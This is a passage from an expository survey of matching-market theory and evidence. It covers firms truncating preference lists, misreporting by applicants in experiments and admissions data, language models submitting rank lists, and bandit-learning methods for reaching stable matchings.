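A firm rarely knows the other lists, so it can't work out who its best stable partner is. Coles and Shorrer build on a theorem by Roth and Rothblum (1999) about such firms. Suppose a firm knows nothing that distinguishes any two workers except its own preference between them. That is, if any two workers swapped their lists and their places on the other firms' lists, the firm would think the new market just as likely as the old one. Then some truncation is at least as good for the firm as any other list.

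To see why, suppose the firm is deciding which of two workers to put fourth and which fifth. By symmetry, its chance of hiring the worker in fourth place is the same whichever of them it puts there, and is at least as high as its chance of hiring the worker in fifth place. So it should put the one it prefers fourth. For a similar reason, if it leaves one of them off its list, it should leave off the one it likes less.

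Truncating its list can leave a firm with an empty position, even when truncation is the best lie available. Coles and Shorrer consider two workers and two firms with random complete lists. When the workers propose, an honest firm gets its first choice with probability 5/8 and its second with probability 3/8. If it lists only its first choice, it gets her with probability 6/8 and otherwise has a vacancy. Suppose the firm values its first choice at 10, its second at 1 and a vacancy at 0. Honesty is then worth about 6.6 on average and truncation 7.5. With the other values unchanged, honesty is better if the second choice is worth more than 3⅓.

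In larger markets of this kind, a firm can cut most of its list with little risk. With 1,000 on each side, its best stable partner is about seventh on its list on average, so it will seldom lose her by cutting the bottom half. In Coles and Shorrer's simulations, a firm that cuts the bottom half gets an average rank of 126.5, counting a vacancy as rank 1,001. They prove that as the market grows, the fraction of the list left after the best cut approaches zero. When a cut brings an improvement, the new worker is equally likely to be anyone still on the list, so with 41 names left, her average rank is 21.

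In a market with 10,000 firms and 10,000 workers, a firm's score is 10,001 minus its worker's rank on its list. A firm that knows nothing about anyone else's list can raise its average score by roughly 10% by truncating its own list optimally. A firm that knew every list could raise it by about 12%, so in this market most of the possible gain is available without that knowledge.

These results assume equal numbers of firms and workers and independent preferences, the conditions under which firms have most to gain. They also assume that a vacancy is only one place worse than the last worker on the list. Coles and Shorrer prove that a more risk-averse firm should cut less from its list, whatever it believes about the others. A firm should also cut less if it thinks other firms' rankings resemble its own. If all firms rank the workers in the same order, there is only one stable matching, so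 a firm that cuts its list can gain nothing and may lose its worker.

A firm has less reason to cut its list when others cut theirs. In the market with two firms, if one lists only its first choice, the other does best to be honest. The honest firm then averages 7.75, and the firm that cut its list averages 7.5. In simulations with 30 workers and 30 firms, Coles and Shorrer found an equilibrium in which every firm lists its top 14 workers. In that equilibrium, a single firm gains very little from cutting its own list. Compared with the outcome when all firms are honest, firms as a group do better, workers do worse, and more positions stay empty.

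### Uncertainty can make unstable matchings last

So far, a market with only one stable matching has offered no gain to a firm with one position. Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Centralized Matching with Incomplete Information*, show that this can change when firms are unsure of the workers' preferences. They study the version in which firms propose and workers may lie. With the roles exchanged, their main example is this market, in which the firms don't know w2's second choice:

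| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f3, f2 | f1 | w2, w1, w3 |
| w2 | f2, f1, f3 or f2, f3, f1 (equally likely) | f2 | w1, w2, w3 |
| w3 | f3, f2, f1 | f3 | w2, w1, w3 |

A first choice is worth 5 to a firm, a second choice 2, a third choice 1 and a vacancy 0. If everyone is honest, every worker gets her first choice at once, and this is the only stable matching whichever list w2 has. But suppose f1 and f3 both leave w1 off their lists. She then goes to f2 and displaces w2, who proposes to her second choice:

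| w2's second choice | f1 gets | f2 gets | f3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | w2 | w1 | w3 |
| f3 | w3 | w1 | w2 |

On average f1 now gets 3 instead of 2, f2 gets 5 instead of 2, and f3 gets 3 instead of 1. No firm can do better by changing its own list, so these lists are an equilibrium. If f1 accepted w1 again, it would always get her, which is worth only 2. If it truncated its list to w2 alone, it would average 2.5, because it would have a vacancy half the time. f1 does best by dropping w1 from the middle of its list, so truncation is no longer always the best lie.

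The matching is unstable in both cases. When w2's second choice is f3, f1 ends up with w3, although f1 and w1 would both rather have each other. f1 turned w1 away because w2's second choice might have been f1, and it would have kept her if it had known w2's list.

In another equilibrium of the same market, f3 has a vacancy when w2 has one of its possible lists. The rural hospitals theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to stable matchings for a single set of lists, and the two equilibria involve different submitted lists.

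A little uncertainty can also affect a large market. Fernandez and colleagues construct a market with n workers and n firms, then add one worker, one firm and some uncertainty about a single worker's ranking. The resulting market has an equilibrium that moves the firms up their lists by about n/2 places on average. They chose the preferences to produce this effect, so the example doesn't indicate how often it happens. Honest reporting by everyone is also an equilibrium in these markets. If all the workers rank the firms alike, or all the firms rank the workers alike, every equilibrium in their model in which the workers report honestly gives the stable matching.

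In the unstable equilibria, the submitted lists have only one stable matching. An office that ran both the worker-proposing and firm-proposing versions of the procedure on those lists would find no difference and might conclude that firms had nothing to gain by lying, even though some had gained by lying. The small differences in the residency data therefore do not prove that the programmes were honest.

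## Do participants report truthfully when it is in their interest?

Workers gain nothing by submitting a false preference list under worker-proposing deferred acceptance, but many do so anyway. These workers are easiest to count in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the value of each job to each participant and so knows each participant's true ranking.

### Truthful lists in the laboratory

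In *School Choice with Consent*, Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2022) report an online experiment with 500 people in which 43.9% of the lists submitted under deferred acceptance were truthful. Each market had five workers and five firms with one position each. Participants played the workers, kept the same role for 20 rounds, and ranked all five firms in every round. They earned 25 points for getting their first choice, and 18, 12, 7 or 3 points for their second to fifth choices. Everyone knew all the workers' preferences, the firms' rankings and the exact procedure, but nobody received advice on how to report.

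Other participants faced Kesten's efficiency-adjusted version, which removes proposals that hurt other workers without helping the worker who makes them. More of their lists were truthful than under the standard version, 67.0% on average, although Cerrone and colleagues had expected fewer because the adjusted version is not strategy-proof. The rate was 70.9% when workers could choose to consent to the adjustment, 68.2% when it applied unless they objected, and 62.2% when they had no say.

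The choice of market may explain part of the gap. If everyone is honest, and everyone consents to the adjustment, the workers earn these points:

| Worker | Deferred acceptance | Adjusted version |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | 3 (last choice) | 3 (last choice) |
| w2 | 12 (third choice) | 25 (first choice) |
| w3 | 7 (fourth choice) | 25 (first choice) |
| w4 | 12 (third choice) | 25 (first choice) |
| w5 | 7 (fourth choice) | 12 (third choice) |

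Under deferred acceptance, an honest w1 gets her last choice. If the others are honest, no list can get her anything better, so all 120 of her possible lists lead to the same job. Workers w3 and w5 get their fourth choices, so they can do worse only if they rank their fifth choice above their fourth. These three workers therefore gain very little from honesty. Under the adjusted version, honesty gets three of the five workers their first choice.

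Cerrone and colleagues found that the workers who gained most from the adjustment were more truthful, while w1 and w5 were much less truthful than the others. The gap between the two rules might be smaller in a market where deferred acceptance gave truthful workers better jobs.

These gains can't fully explain how truthfully participants reported, because workers gained most when the adjustment was compulsory, and participants were least truthful in that variant of the three. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that some participants resented having no choice, or saw their list as the only influence they had left. They also suggest that the adjusted version is so complicated that some people couldn't see how to manipulate it and told the truth instead.

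The rate of truthful reporting under deferred acceptance varies a lot between experiments. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites one classic experiment in which about 72% of reports were truthful and a review that gives a range of 30% to 70%.

Shimada (2025), in *An experimental study on strategic preference formation in two-sided matching markets*, looked at what false lists have in common. People played the workers, and a computer played the firms. In one treatment, the firms used their true rankings. In the other, they favoured workers who had ranked them highly, as employers may do to avoid having their offers turned down. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy only in the first treatment, and the matchings were less stable in the second. But in both treatments, most false lists fitted what Shimada calls the compromise strategy. People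 tend to favour an option in between when one option is extreme.

### Residency matching and university admissions

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't observe true preferences, but they can ask about them. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 American medical students during the 2012 residency match, after they had submitted their lists and before they knew the results. Of these students, 17% said their list was not their true order of preference. About 5% said they had chosen it strategically, and 11% gave another reason. Only two people said they had made a mistake.

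The other reasons often concerned location, family or a partner. Some of these students may have ranked programmes in the order they wanted to attend them, which economists count as truthful, but taken "preferences" to mean only their view of the programmes themselves. The 5% who described their lists as strategic more clearly made a mistake. Since Roth and Peranson had found hardly any applicants who might gain by truncating their lists, almost all of the strategic students must have been wasting their effort.

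Men were more likely than women to say they had been strategic (7% versus 4%). Strategic lists were also more common among students with weaker academic records and those applying to competitive specialties. Pressure from hospitals explains little of the misreporting. Sixteen students said that an interviewer had offered them a higher ranking in exchange for a high place on their list, and only three of these students misreported.

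These students had unusually good information. The match's website explained that reporting honestly was best and offered tutorials on the algorithm, and many medical schools also advised their students. Only 23 of the roughly 122 schools the researchers contacted took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for all students.

A survey at a single medical school suggests wider confusion. In *Misunderstanding the Match*, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) asked third-year students what would affect their rank lists. Of the 140 who replied, 88 said their "perceived competitiveness" would influence their list at least moderately. Competitiveness shouldn't affect the list at all, because a rejection by one hospital doesn't reduce an applicant's chances at the next.

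Researchers can use scholarships to find errors in applicants' rankings without asking applicants what they prefer. Some universities list the same programme twice, once with funding and once without. An applicant who ranks the unfunded entry higher, or lists only that one, has made a mistake unless she would rather pay. *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2022) brings together three such studies, by Shorrer and Sóvágó on Hungary, Artemov, Che and He on Australia, and Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer on Israel.

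| Admissions | Applicants who could make this error | Applicants who made it | Applicants whose result it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges in Hungary | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 669 to 1,479 |
| Colleges in Australia | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 14 to 201 |
| Graduate programmes in Israel | 672 | 130 (19%) | 3 to 10 |

The last column shows how many applicants would have had a different result if they had corrected their error and nobody else had changed anything. The figures are ranges because they depend on true preferences, which the researchers could only partly infer. In Hungary, 4% to 9% of the errors mattered, or 0.7% to 1.6% of the applicants who could have made one. In Australia, the share of errors that mattered could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

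These studies detect only one kind of mistake, so they can't show how many lists are false in total. Other mistakes can do more harm. Meisner (2021), in *Report-Dependent Utility and Strategy-Proofness*, cites a study by Chen and Pereyra that compared Mexican students' school applications with their survey answers. Chen and Pereyra found that 22% of the students had not ranked their favourite school first, and that 23% of those students would have got in if they had. About one student in twenty therefore missed a place at her favourite school because of how she ranked schools.

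### A guarantee that is hard to see

Workers may misreport because the benefit of honesty is hard to recognise. To see that a mechanism is strategy-proof, a worker has to compare the results of an honest list and a false one for each set of lists the other participants might submit. A worker who instead compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of a lie may decide to lie.

Li proposed a standard called obvious strategy-proofness in 2017. A mechanism meets it if, at every point where a worker could first depart from honesty, the worst outcome she could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best she could get by departing.

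Suppose all firms rank w1 first, w2 second and w3 third. Deferred acceptance then gives the same matching as letting the workers choose jobs in that order. Taking turns is obviously strategy-proof, because each worker sees which jobs are left and gets whichever she picks. Submitting lists in advance is still strategy-proof, but not obviously so, because w2 and w3 don't yet know which jobs will be left.

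An obviously strategy-proof version can exist even if the firms' rankings differ slightly. Suppose all firms rank w1 and w2 above everyone else, but f1 prefers w1 and f2 prefers w2. The office can ask w1 whether f1 is her favourite firm. If she says yes, she gets the job immediately. If she says no, she keeps first claim on f1, so an honest "no" can't leave her with anything worse than f1. The office then asks w2 the same question about f2.

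When firms disagree more about how to rank workers, there may be no obviously strategy-proof version, as an earlier section explained. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* adds that in large markets where firms rank workers independently and at random, with high probability no version of any stable mechanism is obviously strategy-proof for even most workers.

Some evidence suggests that participants report more truthfully when it is obvious that doing so is in their interest. According to Meisner, Li found more truthful choices when people took turns choosing than under a mechanism where this was not obvious. But nobody gets rejected when people take turns, so a dislike of rejection could also explain the result.

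Obviousness alone doesn't explain Cerrone and colleagues' experiment as easily. The adjusted version isn't even strategy-proof in the ordinary sense, so recognising a guarantee can't be why its participants were more honest. They point out that the adjusted version has a weaker property. A lie can sometimes help, but no lie is an obvious manipulation, the kind that requires no knowledge of the other lists.

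### Workers who dislike rejection

A worker may also fully understand the rule and still prefer to submit a false list because she cares how high on that list her job is. In Meisner's model, a worker who gets a job receives a payoff of v + ρ(r), where v is the job's value and r is its position on her submitted list. The function ρ falls as r rises because she enjoys getting the job she listed first and dislikes learning that several firms turned her down.

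Suppose a worker values f1 at 10 and f2 at 8, and values getting the firm at the top of her submitted list at an extra 1. She is certain that f2 would take her, and thinks that f1 would take her with probability p. An honest list, with f1 first, is then worth 11p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 3p to her on average, and a list with f2 first is worth 9. She should be honest only if p is above one third. If the extra value is only 0.1, this threshold falls to about 5%. A weak dislike of rejection therefore changes the best list mainly for workers who have little chance of getting their favourite job.

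Meisner proves that for every possible list there are beliefs that make it strictly the best one, however small the worker's dislike of rejection is. She has to be nearly certain that only one particular firm would accept her, and she then puts that firm first and orders the others by their small chances of accepting her. But if she gives some probability to every combination of available firms, honesty is best when her dislike of rejection is weak enough. Honesty is also best, however strong the dislike, if for every r the true list gives her at least as good a chance of getting one of its first r firms as any false list does.

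Other economists have suggested a different motive, that workers dislike falling short of their expectations. In the first example, w2 gets f3 with any list that includes it. If she knows this, she expects f3 whichever of these lists she submits, so managing her expectations gives her no reason to lie. If she dislikes rejection, however, she would strictly prefer to put f3 first, because f1 then never rejects her.

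In the survey of medical students, those with weaker records and those applying to competitive specialties misreported more often. This fits Meisner's model in one way, since these students had the most reason to expect rejection. But they also had the least to lose from leaving out a programme that was unlikely to take them, and a student who wrongly believed that an ambitious first choice would hurt her chances elsewhere would misreport in the same way.

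### Does a better explanation help?

If workers misreport because they misunderstand the rule, explaining it better should lead them to report more truthfully. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* with 542 people, some recruited online and others at Cornell University. In each of ten rounds, participants competed with three computerised workers for four prizes. The mechanism was always deferred acceptance, but each participant received one of five explanations of it.

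Two of the explanations taught participants how to calculate the result, one with the usual steps and the other with a menu, which is the set of firms a worker could get given everyone else's lists. Two others taught only that the mechanism is strategy-proof. One used a plain-language version of the textbook definition. The other explained that everyone else's lists determine a participant's menu and that the participant gets their highest-ranked item on it, but not how to calculate the menu. The fifth explanation contained almost no information.

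After the ten rounds, participants answered 18 questions about strategy-proofness. In one, they had to say whether someone who ranks four prizes B, A, C, D and gets C could have got A by ranking it first. She could not, because she ranked A above C and would have got A if it had been available.

| Explanation | Average score on the questions | Truthful lists |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
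| Usual steps of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| Menu, with the full calculation | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| Menu, without the calculation | 71% | 59% |

Participants could learn the procedure without learning that reporting truthfully was best. Of those who studied the usual steps, 76% calculated a complete result correctly on the first attempt and another 8% on the second. But they understood strategy-proofness hardly better than participants who were given almost no information. The short menu explanation worked best, although it raised the share of truthful lists by only 11 percentage points over the version with almost no information.

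Individual participants differed much more than these averages did. Those who scored below about 75% to 80% on the questions submitted truthful lists about half the time, whether their scores were low or middling. Above that level, most rates of truthful reporting were between 80% and 100%. This suggests that partial understanding does little to increase truthful reporting, and may explain why a better average score had so little effect on behaviour. The comparison doesn't prove that understanding made participants truthful, since those who scored well may have differed in other ways, but the pattern remained after Gonczarowski and colleagues controlled for a range of personal characteristics.

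Real applicants also get advice from people who may not understand the mechanism. *A field evaluation of a matching mechanism* (Guillen, Kesten and colleagues, 2022) describes the advice given to university applicants in New South Wales, some of it by the universities, as often confusing and misleading. Rees-Jones cites an experiment by Ding and Schotter in which participants passed advice on to later participants, and truthful reporting became less common over time.

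### Mistakes that cost almost nothing

Most of the mistakes in the scholarship studies did not affect the outcome for the person who made them. Artemov and colleagues also report that in Hungary mistakes were more common when the expected loss from them was smaller. A worker who knows that a firm will not hire her may not care where she ranks it or whether she lists it at all.

Artemov and colleagues built a model of what happens to the matching if workers are careless only when it does them little harm. The model has a fixed number of firms, each with many positions, which rank workers by score. A firm's *cutoff* is the lowest score among the workers it hires, and the firm is within a worker's reach if her score is above its cutoff. A matching is stable if every worker gets her favourite firm within reach.

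As the numbers of workers and positions grow, the cutoffs become predictable. Suppose a worker has a score of 60 at every firm, and f1's cutoff is almost certain to be between 79 and 81. She can rank f1 first, rank it last or leave it out, and her match will almost certainly be the same. But if f2's cutoff is about 40 and f2 is her favourite of the firms whose cutoffs she meets, she would lose the job there by leaving it out.

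Artemov and colleagues use a looser condition than ordinary equilibrium, which they call *robust equilibrium*. For any small loss ε, every worker must get within ε of her highest possible average payoff once the market is large enough. They prove two results:

- Almost all workers may submit untruthful lists in a robust equilibrium. The share who do so can approach 100% as the market grows.
- Under certain conditions, the share of workers who get their favourite firm within reach also approaches 100%, and the matching approaches the one that honest lists would have produced.

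The second result needs conditions because a worker may seem to meet a firm's cutoff but still be unable to get hired there. In the second example, when w3 lists f3 first, f1 hires w1, whom it ranks last, so w3 seems to meet its cutoff. But if she proposed to f1, she would start the chain of rejections that ends with f1 hiring w2. She therefore loses nothing by leaving f1 off her list, even though the resulting matching is unstable.

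Making such a market larger isn't enough to solve this problem. Artemov and colleagues therefore assume that every combination of preferences and scores can occur, and that workers report truthfully with at least some small probability. A change in one worker's list is then unlikely to set off a chain long enough to move the cutoffs much. A worker can treat the cutoffs as fixed, and has to include the firms that matter to her in her list.

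Cerrone and colleagues' small market gives some support to the idea that many false lists need not change the matching much. If each list under deferred acceptance had independently had a 43.9% chance of being truthful, all five would have been truthful less than 2% of the time. Yet 73.5% of the matchings were either the one that truthful lists would have produced or one of three efficiency-adjusted versions of it. However, the payoffs showed that many false lists in this market could do no harm.

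Mistakes that do applicants little harm can still mislead researchers and policymakers. Suppose a reform gives disadvantaged students a better chance at a popular school. Students who used to leave it off their lists because they had no hope of getting in may now apply. In simulations by Artemov and colleagues, predictions that assumed everyone would keep their old lists were wrong for 40% of applicants. Predictions were wrong for 25% when they assumed that applicants preferred every school they listed to every school they left out, and for 4.5% when they assumed only that each applicant had got her favourite of the schools she could get into.

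The theory depends on workers judging correctly which firms are out of reach. Some of the Mexican students misjudged their chances, since almost a quarter of those who did not put their favourite school first would have got in if they had.

### Language models as workers

Language models may increasingly make such choices on people's behalf. Hoshino and colleagues put GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the role of workers. Each market had five workers and five firms, and every worker knew everyone's preferences. They ran 100 trials in each setting, varying the preferences and whether the prompt described jobs, high schools or nursery schools.

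Their instructions for deferred acceptance and the adjusted version came from Cerrone and colleagues' experiment. Two of the markets also appeared in the published version of that experiment, from 2024, which allows a comparison with people. Hoshino and colleagues report these shares of truthful lists:

| Mechanism | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
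| Efficiency-adjusted version | 87% | about 70% |

The models were more truthful than people under both rules. Unlike people, they were more truthful under deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, as the theory would suggest. In these two markets, at least one worker could gain by lying under the adjusted version if the others were honest, but the models often got a worse job by lying.

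The language models also submitted some untruthful lists under strategy-proof rules. When workers chose in a random order, 99% to 100% of lists were truthful. Under top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof, Gemini's rate was mostly between 70% and 90%. GPT-5.2 submitted fewer truthful lists under several rules when the prompt described a labour market instead of schools, although the markets were otherwise identical.

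The comparison with people covers only two models and two small markets with fixed preferences, and Hoshino and colleagues warn that other models or prompts could give different results. The models made one decision per trial, whereas people in the 2022 version of the experiment played 20 rounds for money. Hoshino and colleagues also used only the compulsory form of the adjustment, under which people in the 2022 version were less truthful than under the other two forms.

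The models' training data probably also included descriptions of these mechanisms. Some models' responses named the mechanism or mentioned dominant strategies, although the instructions did neither. Their truthful reporting may therefore come partly from recalled textbook advice, which wouldn't necessarily help with an unfamiliar rule.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether better explanations help language models. They chose four older models that still made enough mistakes to study (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B), and noted that more capable models already reported almost truthfully. In markets with four workers and four firms, the four models put 4.2% of firm pairs in the wrong order under deferred acceptance. Each list contains six pairs, so this is about one wrong pair in every four lists.

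A short statement that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" reduced the error to 0.2%, and describing the procedure as a tree of acceptances and rejections reduced it to 1.7%. Asking the models to plan through the rounds or think about what others would do made their lists worse overall. Telling them to be risk-averse raised the error to about 19%, even though an honest list is best whatever a worker's attitude to risk.

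Zhu and colleagues also tried an obviously strategy-proof version, which asks workers yes-or-no questions like those put to w1 and w2 above. They knew of no earlier test of such a version of deferred acceptance, with people or with models. GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes, and Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions. Claude made 16 in 194, or about 8%, even though honesty was obviously best. These figures count individual decisions, so they don't show whether the questions produced fewer errors than asking for full lists.

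## Can workers who are still learning their preferences reach the best stable matching?

So far we have assumed that every worker knows which firms she prefers. A worker who takes short jobs through an online platform may have to learn this by working at each firm several times, because a single day there can be unusually good or bad. Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019), in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, study this problem by combining deferred acceptance with the *multi-armed bandit*, the standard mathematical model of choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value.

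### The repeated market

A market has N workers and K firms, with K ≥ N, and runs for T rounds. The platform knows how the firms rank the workers. Each worker has a fixed average reward at each firm, such as 1 at f2 and 0.8 at f1, and truly prefers the firm with the higher average, but she doesn't know these averages. In each round she sends the platform a ranked list of firms, works at the firm it assigns her, and sees a reward equal to her average there plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, she learns almost nothing about a difference of 0.2 from one round. She learns nothing about the other firms in that round, and nobody else sees her reward. A worker who has to learn her preferences this way is called a *bandit learner*.

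*Regret* is the total reward that a worker can expect to lose over the T rounds compared with spending all of them at a benchmark firm. Liu and colleagues use two benchmarks:

- Regret against the best stable partner is T times her average reward at her best stable partner, minus her expected total reward.
- Regret against the worst stable partner is the same calculation with her worst stable partner.

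In the first example, w1 has two stable partners, f2 and f1. If f2 is worth 1 to her, f1 is worth 0.8, and she spends 1,000 rounds at f1, her regret is 200 against her best stable partner and zero against her worst. A learning method works well if regret grows much more slowly than T, because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. Researchers usually aim for regret that grows like the logarithm of T.

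Regret can also be negative, since a worker may spend time at a better firm than she could have in any stable matching. Low regret therefore doesn't imply stability. In the second example, if w1 and w2 exchange the jobs they have in the only stable matching, both have negative regret and w3 has zero regret, but w3 and f1 block the matching. *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* (Hosseini, Roy and Zhang, 2024) shows this with a very similar market.

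### Explore first, then match

The simplest method that Liu and colleagues study is *explore-then-commit*. For the first h × K rounds, the platform ignores the workers' lists and rotates the workers through the K firms, so that each worker spends h rounds at each firm. Each worker then ranks the firms by her average reward at each. The platform runs worker-proposing deferred acceptance once on these rankings and keeps the resulting matching for the remaining rounds.

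The lists will often contain errors, but many errors do no harm. A list is *valid* if every firm it ranks above the worker's best stable partner really is better for her than that partner. If all the lists are valid, every worker gets a firm at least as good as her best stable partner.

To prove this, let A be the true worker-optimal stable matching. Suppose a worker's valid list places some firm f above her partner in A. She then truly prefers f, and since A is stable under the true preferences, A must match f with a worker whom f prefers to her. So she and f do not block A under the submitted lists, and A is stable for those lists too. Deferred acceptance therefore gives every worker a firm that she lists at least as high as her partner in A. Because her list is valid, that firm is truly at least as good for her.

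In the first example, w2's best stable partner is f3, her second choice. If she wrongly lists f3 above f1, the matching stays the same. But if w1 wrongly lists f1 above f2, both she and w3 lose their first choice.

The exploration has to be long enough to make such errors unlikely. Let D be the smallest gap in average reward between any worker's best stable partner and a firm she likes less. After h rounds at each of two firms whose true averages differ by D, the probability that she ranks them in the wrong order is at most e^(−hD²/4). At most N × K comparisons matter, so the probability that any list is invalid is at most NK × e^(−hD²/4). A longer exploration costs more reward in proportion to h, but this probability falls exponentially. Liu and colleagues balance the two by choosing

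h = (4/D²) × ln(1 + T·D²·N/4).

With three workers, three firms and 100,000 rounds, this gives:

| Smallest gap D | Rounds at each firm (h) | Total exploration | Probability of an invalid list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 2,650 | about 7,950 rounds | at most 1.2% |
| 0.2 | about 800 | about 2,400 rounds | at most 0.3% |

When D is 0.1, ten times as many rounds would raise h only from 2,650 to about 3,570. Regret against the best stable partner therefore grows logarithmically with T.

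The method requires the platform to know D, but D depends on the averages that the workers are trying to learn. The platform doesn't see the rewards, so it can't decide when to stop exploring by checking whether the averages look clear. The method also makes every worker try every firm, even if she already knows what she wants.

A small gap between one worker's payoffs at two firms can also cause another worker a large loss. Suppose there are two workers and two firms, and both firms prefer w1. She gets 0.51 on average at f1 and 0.50 at f2, while w2 gets 0 at f1 and 1 at f2. If w1 wrongly lists f2 first, she loses 0.01 per round and w2 loses 1. A single learner loses little by confusing two almost equally good firms, but here w1's mistake harms w2, and nothing w2 learns can prevent that. Detecting a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 samples. If w1's gap is smaller than about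 1/√T, T rounds are too few to detect it reliably, and w2's regret grows in proportion to T.

### Ranking by upper confidence bounds

Liu and colleagues' other method doesn't require anyone to know D. In each round t, a worker gives each firm a score called an *upper confidence bound*. The score is her average reward at that firm plus a bonus of √(3 ln t / 2n), where n is the number of rounds she has worked there. A firm she has never tried gets an infinite score. She ranks the firms from highest score to lowest, and the platform runs worker-proposing deferred acceptance every round.

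The bonus raises a worker's estimates of firms she knows little about. If she is learning alone and overrates a firm, she chooses it, and the extra samples correct her mistake. In a market, she may rank the firm first and still not get to work there, so she may not get the samples she needs to correct it.

With this method, every worker's regret against her *worst* stable partner grows only logarithmically, at most on the order of NK ln T/D², where D is now the smallest gap between any two firms for any worker. To see why, suppose the matching in some round is not truly stable. Then some worker w and firm f truly prefer each other to their partners. The matching was stable for the submitted lists, and the platform used f's true ranking, so w must have listed her current firm, g, above f.

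She is working at g, so she gets another sample of the firm she overrated. If the true gap between f and g is d, this mistake can produce at most 5 + 6 ln T/d² such rounds on average over T rounds. For a gap of 0.2 and 100,000 rounds, that is about 1,730. Unstable matchings therefore become rare, and a stable matching never gives a worker a firm worse than her worst stable partner.

The same argument doesn't work for the best stable partner, because workers can get stuck in a stable matching that is bad for them. Liu and colleagues give this market:

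| Worker | True list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2, f3 | f1 | w2, w3, w1 |
| w2 | f2, f1, f3 | f2 | w1, w2, w3 |
| w3 | f3, f1, f2 | f3 | w3, w1, w2 |

In the worker-optimal stable matching, all three workers get their first choice. Suppose w3 overrates f1 and lists it above f3, while the other two list the firms correctly. Firm f1 holds w3 and rejects w1, who proposes to f2 and displaces w2. Then w2 proposes to f1 and displaces w3, who goes to f3. Worker w3 started the same chain of rejections in the second example, but here she starts it by mistake.

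Worker w3 is still matched with her true favourite, so her mistake doesn't hurt her. But because she doesn't work at f1, she gets no new samples that could correct her opinion of it. As long as w1 and w2 rank the firms correctly, the same matching recurs in every round, and these two never get their best stable partners back. The matching is stable under the true preferences, so neither of them has any regret relative to her worst stable partner.

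The two firms gain from the error. Firm f1 gets its first choice instead of its last, and f2 gets its first choice instead of its second. Firm f1 could have produced the same matching by listing only w2.

w2's own exploration is unlikely to free them. When she lists f3 above f1, she goes to f3 and w3 gets a round at f1. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the averages for neighbouring firms on w1's and w2's lists differed by 1, while w3's averages for f3 and f1 differed by only 0.05. With these gaps and 100,000 rounds, w2 would go to f3 in this way at most about 74 times on average, but w3 would need roughly 6,900 rounds at f1 before her bonus for it fell below 0.05. Averaged over the simulation's 100 runs, the regret of w1 and w2 against their best stable partners grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

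### Reaching the best stable partner without knowing the gap

The failure suggests that workers should not leave exploration to the matching procedure. Kong and Li (2023), in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, developed a method that separates exploration from matching, as explore-then-commit does, but lets workers decide when they have explored enough. Workers apply directly to firms without a platform, each firm hires its favourite applicant for one round, and everyone can see who worked where.

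1. The workers number themselves. All of them apply to f1, and the one it hires becomes number 1 and applies to f2 from then on. The others apply to f1 again to settle who is number 2, and so on for N rounds.
2. They rotate through the firms in the order of their numbers, so that no two apply to the same firm. They do this in blocks of 2, 4, 8 and more rounds.
3. After each block, every worker calculates a range for each firm that almost certainly contains its true average. If these ranges separate her top N firms from one another and from the rest, she applies to a firm in a special checking round. Otherwise she stays out.
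4. When the workers see that all N of them have worked in a checking round, they begin deferred acceptance. Each applies to the firms in her estimated order until one keeps her, and then stays there.

A worker only needs to know the order of her top N firms. Deferred acceptance stops once workers have proposed to N different firms, so her best stable partner is always among her top N.

The regret against the best stable partner is at most of the order of K ln T/D², where D is now the smallest gap among a worker's top N + 1 firms. Basu and colleagues had earlier bounded regret against the same benchmark, but their bound could grow exponentially as the gap shrank. Wang and Li (2025) report in *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* that Zhang and colleagues had, in 2022, reached the same order as Kong and Li.

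Workers who don't know D can still need to explore for much longer. With a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, two ranges typically separate only after about 27,600 samples of each firm, roughly ten times as many as explore-then-commit uses. With three firms, that would take up most of the rounds, and because the blocks double in length, the workers would not finish exploring in time. The guarantee becomes useful when the market runs for longer or the gaps are larger.

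*Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2024) also removes the need for workers to observe one another. Each worker sees only her own past applications and rewards. Rewards in the model contain no noise, so one round at a firm reveals its value. A contented worker usually returns to the same firm but sometimes experiments with another. If her reward falls and does not recover in the next round, she becomes discontented and mostly stays out of the market until an experiment succeeds.

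Shah and colleagues prove that, for any probability below 100%, some version of this rule puts the workers in their best stable matching with at least that probability in every sufficiently late round. They don't bound the regret, and progress can be slow. They simulated a market with three workers and three firms from 1,000 starting points. The share of runs in a stable matching levelled off within 10,000 rounds, but the share in the best one was still rising after that.

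### How much regret is unavoidable?

Sankararaman and colleagues proved in 2021 that, even when all firms rank the workers alike, for any reasonable method there are markets where a worker's regret is at least on the order of N ln T/D² or K ln T/D, whichever is larger. The first term comes from other workers' learning. A low-ranked worker loses her firm whenever a higher-ranked worker tries it, and each higher-ranked worker may need ln T/D² rounds there to decide that she prefers another firm.

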